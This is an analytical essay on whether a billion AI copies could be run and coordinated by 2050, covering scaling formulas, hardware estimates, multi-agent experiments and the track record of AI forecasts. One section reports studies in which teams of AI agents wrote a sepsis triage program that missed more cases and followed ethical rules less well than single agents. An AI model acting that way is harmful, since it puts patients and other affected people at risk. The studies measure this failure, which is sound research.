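It is harder to know what a larger mind would be like. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram imagines a brain with 100 trillion neurons, about a thousand times as many as a person has. He suggests that it might handle millions of concepts, compared with the roughly 30,000 common words in human languages. It could also hold more than the five to seven items people can keep in working memory, and so follow more deeply nested sentences and arguments. It might find analogies between distant fields that no person has time to learn.

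Wolfram expects that a bigger brain with the same design would still have a single thread of experience, and would probably take longer to reach a decision because it would have more data to process. Many systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to follow every step. A bigger brain would find more of the shortcuts that do exist, but where there are none it would still have to follow every step.

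This is informed speculation, and it includes no rule for converting size into ability. The owner also couldn't make a larger mind by joining existing copies, because someone would have to train the new network. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a network 100 times larger takes 100 times as much computing to train on the same text, and 10,000 times as much if the developer increases the text in proportion. With the same proportional increase in text, a network a billion times larger takes 10¹⁸ times as much.

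That leaves many copies as the most practical way to use the capacity of a billion brains.

### Why a billion copies may not do a billion times as much

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a task when part of it has to happen in sequence:

**speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)**

Here s is the share of the task that must happen in sequence and N is the number of workers. Suppose a task takes one brain 100 hours, and one of those hours can't be divided. A hundred brains finish the other 99 hours of work in 59 minutes, so the whole task takes about two hours, a 50-fold speed-up. A billion brains do the divisible part almost instantly but still need the one hour, so the speed-up is 100-fold. One mind running 100 times faster would also finish the task in an hour.

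The law applies to a single task of fixed size, not to extra workers taking on extra tasks, and it overestimates the speedup because it ignores communication time. A billion copies working on one task reach half of the ideal billionfold speedup only if no more than a billionth of the work is sequential. Bostrom's book describes problems that probably don't come close to meeting this condition, because they have many interdependent parts and nobody can check one step without the others. He suggests that some strategy, art and scientific breakthroughs may be like this, and that a loosely connected group might be unable to solve such problems at all.

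A different formula applies when many copies answer the same question and then vote or average their answers. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each additional copy adds little. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard correction from survey statistics:

**number of independent judges = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

The correlation ρ is 0 if the copies' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are equivalent to 9.2 independent judges and a billion are equivalent to 10. No number of copies can exceed the equivalent of 1/ρ independent judges unless the correlation keeps falling as the group grows.

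Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with up to 30 copies of a small language model, which answered questions, read one another's answers and revised their own. The final answers from 30 copies were only as varied as those from 1.2 to 1.8 independent copies, depending on the test. Mixing models from three developers raised the ceiling to between 1.8 and 2.9.

These figures make the copies look more redundant than they are, because the measure also counts agreement on correct answers as redundancy. A model that was always right would score one. But the ceiling also appeared when the researchers looked only at whether answers were right or wrong. On a hard arithmetic test, accuracy rose from 10% to 26–28%, and it rose about as much when each copy reconsidered its own answer alone as when the copies debated.

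The voting formula stops mattering if a computer can check the answers. One correct proof is enough, even if every other copy fails.

Research adds a further problem, because people who work on similar questions at the same time often duplicate each other's work. A common simplification is that output grows as a power of effort:

**output = effort^λ**

If λ is 0.5, output grows as the square root of effort, so a hundred researchers produce ten times as much as one, and a billion produce about 32,000 times as much. The result depends heavily on this assumed value of λ. A billion researchers produce 500 times as much as one if λ is 0.3, and 16 million times as much if it is 0.8. The formula is meant for one field with a limited set of problems, not for a billion people with unrelated jobs.

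Historical evidence doesn't settle the value of λ. In the discussion under the reading-group guide, the commenter PhilGoetz reports, based on four lists of major advances, that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists rose about as much, which would put λ near zero. But he hadn't published the analysis, and other commenters replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said the first prizewinning experiments were fairly simple and each later one was much harder. If that is the main reason, advances per scientist fell because problems got harder over time, not because scientists got in each other's way.

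| Rule | Example | 100 brains | A billion brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full addition | Unrelated jobs | 100 times the work | A billion times the work |
| Amdahl's law | 1% of one task is sequential | 50 times faster | 100 times faster |
| Correlated errors | Votes on one question, correlation 0.1 | 9.2 independent judges | 10 independent judges |
| Diminishing returns | Research in one field, λ = 0.5 | 10 times the output | 32,000 times the output |

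### The case for near-full addition

Copies of an AI have advantages that human groups lack. A developer trains the model once, and every copy starts with the same knowledge, whereas each human researcher needs decades of education. Bostrom writes in his book that digital minds might also share memories directly, and that their components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons. A "copy clan", his term for a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would also avoid the conflicts of purpose that make human organisations inefficient.

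The easiest way to get full value from the copies is to give them separate jobs. If a billion customers each ask a different question, no copy has to wait for another, so neither Amdahl's law nor the voting formula applies. *Counting AGIs* compares adding 100 million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, to nearly doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. This is a good comparison for a large collective, but doubling the workforce would not double output if the number of factories, laboratories and customers stayed the same.

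Large groups of agents can also work on one hard problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that OpenAI used many agents together to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because agents can try many approaches at once and check the results.

Copies of AI systems might more than offset diminishing returns in research. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman discusses a period in which the amount of computing a dollar buys grew a millionfold while the research workforce behind it grew 18-fold. He argues that if computers do the research, the same improvement would supply roughly a million times as many researchers, far more than the 18-fold increase that was needed. This is his reply to people who take these figures as evidence that progress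 will eventually stop.

His argument works for labour, but researchers also need equipment. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI researchers would compete with their own experiments for chips. It argues that if the copies' ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, a laboratory should run no copies and use the chips for experiments. That goes too far, because copies could also write code and catch mistakes before an expensive experiment began. But a company that used all its chips to run AI researchers would have none left to test their ideas.

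### How many copies the hardware can run

A chip may support more or fewer AI workers than its number of brain-equivalents. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so this is roughly four workers per brain-equivalent on Carlsmith's central estimate. Epoch AI counts only tasks that AI can already do, so the 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees.

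If OpenAI's computing power kept quadrupling every year and each worker needed the same hardware, 7 million workers would become a billion in 2029. Starting instead from the ends of Epoch AI's interval gives 2026 and 2031. These dates are close to those for the world's chips as a whole, and they depend on the same doubtful growth in spending.

Other estimates concern future systems that match or surpass people:

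- AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed. It reserves 35% of the company's computing power for experiments, which partly answers Inference Magazine's objection.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, given the clusters expected by about 2027. He adds that the copies may have to wait for slower software or for the physical world.
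- Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, estimates that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

Karnofsky's number is so large because he uses estimates in which training an AI takes vastly more computing power than running it. If training turns out to need less, as progress since then suggests, the number of copies would be smaller, unless running the AI also comes to need less.

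All these estimates multiply or divide computing power. They are reasonable guides to how many separate jobs AI could do at once, but they don't account for the effects of copies of the AI having to cooperate.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends mainly on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with teams of up to four agents. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but individual results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse.

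The best result came from financial analysis, where success rose from 35% to 63%. One agent studied the news, another read company filings and a third assessed the business's operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. The worst result came from planning how to craft objects in a game, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Across the planning tasks, success fell from 57% to 17% for agents that worked without communicating, and to between 28% and 35% for the other kinds of team.

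Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total amount of computation as a single agent. Their experiment therefore shows when dividing a fixed amount of computation helps, but it didn't test the effect of adding more. A team with four times as much computation might have done better.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first improves and then declines as agents are added to a team, while the amount of text they process grows with the square of their number. In logical reasoning, going from one agent to eight cut one model's accuracy by 27%. Quadratic growth would be expected if every agent reads what every other agent writes. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and a billion form about 5 × 10¹⁷, so a billion copies could not all talk to each other and would need some kind of hierarchy. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic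 Web Systems* (2026), teams that built software used the least text per agent at about eight agents. That number applies to current methods of organising agents, and better methods may well raise it.

Copies of one model can also fail because they think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine identical agents that had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Judging from the published figures, one service had room for six jobs and the other for two. The agents learned that the larger service had just completed a job, and in some runs all nine chose it, so three failed to get a place while the smaller service stood idle. If each agent had chosen at random, with an 81% chance of picking the larger service, they would have completed 7.3 jobs on average instead of six. Shared knowledge is usually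 an advantage of copies, but here it led them all to the same choice. A manager could easily have prevented this by assigning agents to services.

Even identical agents with the same goal don't behave like one agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team structure about 30 times. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal mattered more.

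The teams' programs put patients at greater risk because they missed more sepsis cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and only 1 to 5 points for the remaining two. More capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

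Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and the teams tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it less often than the single agent did. Those three differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

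This is evidence about priorities more than ability. In an earlier experiment on 12 consulting and software tasks, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. The sepsis result nevertheless weakens the idea of a copy clan, because the agents failed to pursue a goal that a single copy would have pursued, even though they had no conflicting aims.

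Coordination is harder when agents work for different people. Paliskara and colleagues ran 77 scenarios in which several users made competing requests for something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. They compared a single coordinator for all users to a team with a separate agent for each user. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the agents in a team could exchange messages.

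| Task | Measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Booking urgent clinic patients | Patients handled successfully | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen in the computing-budget task, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's models. In another task, where agents arranged group meals and trips, a user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent acted before reading it.

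Teams made up much of the loss when they had better rules. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the clinic teams' success rate to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, both higher than the coordinator's. In the computing-budget task, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator once a leader ranked jobs by value, but the largest teams did not.

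Much of the loss therefore comes from poor organisation, which people can improve, rather than from a fixed limit on teamwork. But these teams are far smaller than those in the forecasts. The largest in the clinic had 52 agents, about half the number in the 100-brain milestone. Bertalanič and Fortuna mention an earlier study that went past 1,000 agents, about a millionth of the billion in the later milestone, and found that the gains levelled off.

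## How accurate dated forecasts have been and how wide their error is

Forecasters could get the date of a billion-brain system wrong by misjudging the brain, the hardware, the software or how well the copies work together. Earlier forecasters faced much the same uncertainties, and enough of their dates have passed to show how large the errors tend to be.

### Scores for old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Most commonly, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts contradicted one another considerably, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed.

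Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to how they built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed. The correction removes the evidence that expertise is useless in forecasting AI, but it doesn't show that experts predict well. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, noted that published dates for human-level AI span about a century, so many must be wrong.

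The collections are also lopsided. About 70% of the individual forecasts in a later collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Optimists are more likely to work on AI, and early dates are more likely to be published. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, these two are the only plausible large biases, and AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative.

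Muehlhauser also noticed that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year, always staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suspects that people with no idea when a technology will arrive choose a date in that window because an earlier date seems rash and a later one overconfident. The year 2050 was already in that window when Kurzweil published his curve in 2001, and it remains there now.

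Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists predictions for 2009 and 2019. He graded the 2009 predictions himself and put his success rate at 86%. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong graded the same predictions independently and gave them much lower marks.

Part of the gap comes from differences in method. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, one participant pointed out that Kurzweil and Armstrong had divided the text into predictions differently. Graders can also disagree about whether "X is Y" means that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. In one case, Armstrong judged more than half of the predictions correct and a reader judged only 10–20% correct, mainly because the reader required every part of a prediction to be right.

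Thirty-four volunteers returned 3,078 grades for the 105 predictions on the 2019 list. They judged more than half of the predictions clearly wrong, and the list considerably worse than the one for 2009. Even allowing for strict graders, that is a poor result for forecasts that looked only twenty years ahead. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used the same book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and warned of overconfidence among experts generally.

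### Why hardware is easier to forecast than ability

In a 2012 review of old technology forecasts, Mullins found that forecasters who extrapolated numerical trends were usually more accurate than those who relied on expert judgement or any other method. It was the most thorough such review that Muehlhauser knew of.

Computing hardware suits this approach well. It has a unit of measurement and decades of price data, and buyers want more of it for less money. If one kind of chip stops improving, engineers have good reason to try another, so a forecaster can predict the price of computing without knowing which design they will use.

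What the hardware will achieve depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule. Muehlhauser pointed out that engineers had probably had computers as powerful as a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but they couldn't build a tiny robot that survives in the wild, finds its own energy and builds a home with others. He therefore put very little weight on dates for human-level AI that are based on when computers match the brain's power.

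Hardware forecasters still make large errors. One reader who graded Kurzweil's predictions thought his worst mistakes were about hardware and biology, and that his software predictions were generally much better. That fits his price curve, which had overshot about 1,200-fold by the end of 2025. Schmidhuber also lowered his estimate of how fast computers improve, from a thousandfold per decade in 2006 to tenfold every five years, or a hundredfold per decade, in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). He expected cheap devices to match one human brain soon and all ten billion "a few decades later", but at his new rate that step would take fifty years.

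The same article reports much wider disagreement about when computers will match people in ability. Kurzweil expected this by 2029, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected it to take well over a hundred years.

### What expert surveys have found

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing whose predictions to count, but their results still depend on who replies. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied.

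In the largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar survey from 2019 and compares it with one from 2016.

The newest results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The panel considered AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost of human labour.

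| Year of survey | Who answered | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | The 29 of them who were among the most-cited AI authors | 2050 |
| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | 2058 |
| 2019 | Researchers contacted for the first time | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 |
| 2026 | Expert panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

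The definitions differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The 2026 experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Their median of 2050 assumes that this happens. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the median to the late 2050s.

Between 2022 and 2023 the median forecast moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT had come out in between, so researchers had reason to change their minds, but a date that can move so far in one year was never accurate to within a decade. Forecasts have also moved later, as when researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 shifted from 2062 to 2076.

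The wording of the question matters even more. Respondents in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. A machine that does every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) raises a further technical problem. Respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to choose how to draw a curve through each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

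A median also hides disagreement. Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 2040, but a few people gave dates many centuries away, which raised the mean to 2081 and the standard deviation to 153 years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The surveys are also not an independent check on the dates forecast for brain-equivalent computing. Muehlhauser found it interesting that experts and hardware trends both pointed to the middle of the century, but he suspected that Moravec and Kurzweil had influenced many of the experts.

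### Forecasts that were too slow

People who forecast AI don't always expect too much too soon. When the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, almost all expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years.

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

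| Forecast | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | End of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most panellists: 80% success on METR tasks that take people about 3 hours | End of 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
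| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered the question in the last row in December 2024, and their median was 28 years too late. The panel's experts were closer in 2025, with a median of 60% for AI solving or substantially helping with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. But according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

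Todd attributes his errors partly to caution. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread low test scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd's results are good evidence that sceptics of recent AI progress were wrong, but weak evidence about 2050. They cover only eighteen months, and Todd chose which forecasts to include, several of them his own. Most of the forecasts concern benchmarks and revenue. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and Todd's own revenue forecast may prove too high.

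Forecasters are also still revising their dates for the near future. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI 2027, gave a 50% chance that AI would replace all human AI researchers before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November he and his colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

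### How the error of a trend grows

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is a better guide to the accuracy of hardware forecasts than anecdotes are. Farmer and Lafond gathered cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they went back to past years, estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes at that point, and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

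They treat progress as a random walk. Costs fall at a steady average rate, but each year brings a shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left them. In the simplest version, the typical error of a forecast is:

**error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)**

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K the typical size of a yearly shock. The error is in natural logarithms, so 0.69 means a factor of two.

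The first term under the root, τ, accounts for shocks that accumulate over time. The second, τ²/m, allows for the chance that the forecaster has misjudged the growth rate, and it eventually becomes the larger of the two. With nine years of data, the terms are equal for a forecast nine years ahead, and the second is almost three times the first for a forecast 24 years ahead.

In practice, a year of fast progress tends to lead into another, which makes errors larger. Farmer and Lafond therefore add a number θ for how much of a shock carries over:

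**error² = K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]**

With θ set to 0.63, the expected errors matched the real ones well for forecasts at nearly every range up to twenty years. Progress was slightly slower than predicted in forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, though data at that range are limited.

Applying this to the price-performance of AI chips requires a value for K, and Epoch AI's twelve quarters of data are too few to estimate one. One option is to assume that AI chips behave like transistors, for which Farmer and Lafond had 37 yearly changes and a K of 0.24. That is generous, because nobody has 37 years of data on AI chips. Using m = 9, for the nine years between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, is more cautious. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their fitted line gives a K of 0.33 at AI chips' current pace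 of improvement.

From the end of 2025 to the start of 2050 is 24 years. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, it will grow about 18,000-fold, and $1,000 will buy about 1,600 brain-equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. The error around that figure is:

| | Transistor history | Nine years of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in logarithms | 2.06 | 4.14 |
| As a factor | 8 | 63 |
| Brain-equivalents for $1,000, one typical error either way | 200 to 12,000 | 25 to 98,000 |
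| Chance of at least 100 by 2050 | 91% | 74% |
| Chance of at least a billion by 2050 | practically none | 0.6% |

A factor of eight is three doublings, or about five years at the current pace. So even if the trend is as regular as the one for transistors, a forecaster who names a single year is being far too precise. Even with an error this large, the table suggests that $1,000 almost certainly won't buy a billion brain-equivalents by 2050, unless the trend changes in a way not seen in these 53 technologies.

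The real uncertainty is probably wider, because Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, such as nuclear power, and nobody knows in advance that AI chips will keep improving. The formula is also approximate for short histories, and 24 years is slightly beyond the range they tested.

A more elaborate model would hardly improve the forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law, which predicts costs from the total number of units ever produced, was only slightly more accurate than predicting them from the date. When one method had a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction.

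The formula doesn't cover the largest data center, whose capacity depends on spending as well as on prices.

### From a date to a probability

Because hardware dates are uncertain, they should be given as the chance of reaching the milestone by each year. For example, the recalculated date for $1,000 of hardware to match 100 brains is 2043. The next table replaces that single date with probabilities by year, using the transistor figures for the trend. The last column also treats the brain estimate as uncertain, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

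| By the start of | Brain fixed at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brain estimate uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | less than 0.1% | 7% |
| 2040 | 18% | 37% |
| 2050 | 91% | 75% |
| 2060 | 99.5% | 94% |

Both columns have the same central date, but the second spreads the probability over a much wider range of dates. Uncertainty about the brain makes an early date more likely as well as a late one.

The billion-brain claim needs more than hardware. Suppose someone predicts that by 2050 one organisation will run a system that does the joint work of a billion people. At least four things have to be true, and a forecaster might give them these probabilities, which are only for illustration:

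- One organisation controls 10²⁴ FLOP/s of computing: 70%.
- AI can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do: 80%.
- One brain-equivalent is enough to run one copy at human speed: 60%.
- A billion copies can work together without wasting most of their effort: 30%.

If the four are independent, the chance of all of them is:

**0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.10**

Three of the four are more likely than not, yet the prediction as a whole has only a 10% chance.

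The conditions are surely not independent, though. If AI speeds up research, it will probably help with chips, algorithms and coordination together. Suppose there is an even chance of a world with fast progress and one with slow progress:

| Condition | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough hardware | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Human-level ability | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| One brain-equivalent per copy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
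| Copies work together | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| All four | 34% | 1.3% | 18% |

Each condition is as likely on average as before, but the chance of all four has risen from 10% to 18%. That chance cannot exceed 30%, the probability of the least likely condition. It could fall below 10% if meeting one condition made another less likely. For instance, if AI were very efficient, companies might have no reason to buy 10²⁴ FLOP/s of chips.

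A forecaster can deal with this by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. For example, the forecaster would estimate how likely coordination is in a world where the hardware exists and AI can do human work. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that all the conditions hold.

The Uncertain Future, a website from the late 2000s, asked visitors for probability curves instead of dates, which made them state how unsure they were. They gave separate curves for AI that copies the brain and AI built in other ways. Visitors could also load a curve based on a well-known person's remarks. The site's designers had to guess at these curves, since hardly any of these people had given probabilities. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had said that human-level AI might take five years or 500, so his curve was very wide.

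### Making a billion-brain forecast checkable

Bengio objects to the La Presse headline partly because of this false precision. He thinks that the more exact such a prediction seems, the more suspicious readers should be, because AI researchers don't even agree on how fast AI will progress.

The surveys support Bengio's point about the lack of agreement, and there is no unit for measuring "a billion times smarter". His objection goes too far if it covers hardware, where forecasters can state a tested margin of error. Uncertainty is also no reason to expect a late date. The same newspaper article included a forecast that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029, which seems much less fanciful now than it did in 2022.

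A forecaster who wanted to answer Bengio could start by grading predictions in public, as Brooks does. On January 1st, 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates up to 2050, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, Brooks (2019) began grading them every year. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, also grades its own predictions. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. If a prediction has several conditions, the report grades it on all of them. But its latest list ends with "AGI 2027" without defining it, and Lee (2026) argues in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this makes it unclear how anyone will grade the prediction.

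The hardware part of a billion-brain forecast is easy to specify. The forecaster has to say whether the capacity belongs to $1,000 of chips, one site or the whole world, and give the target in FLOP/s with the number format, for example "one site with 10²⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits, by Epoch AI's count". If the target were a number of brains, the forecaster could change the brain estimate afterwards.

Ability and integration need separate tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of human-level AI is a reasonable model for testing ability because it specifies the share of tasks, the human standard and the maximum cost. For integration, the forecaster could name a set of large projects and predict how much faster a million copies would finish them than a thousand would. Each part should have its own probability, so that meeting the hardware target doesn't count as success for the whole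 claim.

For $1,000 to buy a billion brain-equivalents by 2050, price-performance must double every 8.6 months. At that rate, $1,000 would buy about 11 brain-equivalents by the end of 2030, compared with about two-thirds of one on the current trend. That gap is nearly four times the typical error for a five-year forecast based on transistor history, so chip prices in 2030 should be enough to tell the two forecasts apart.
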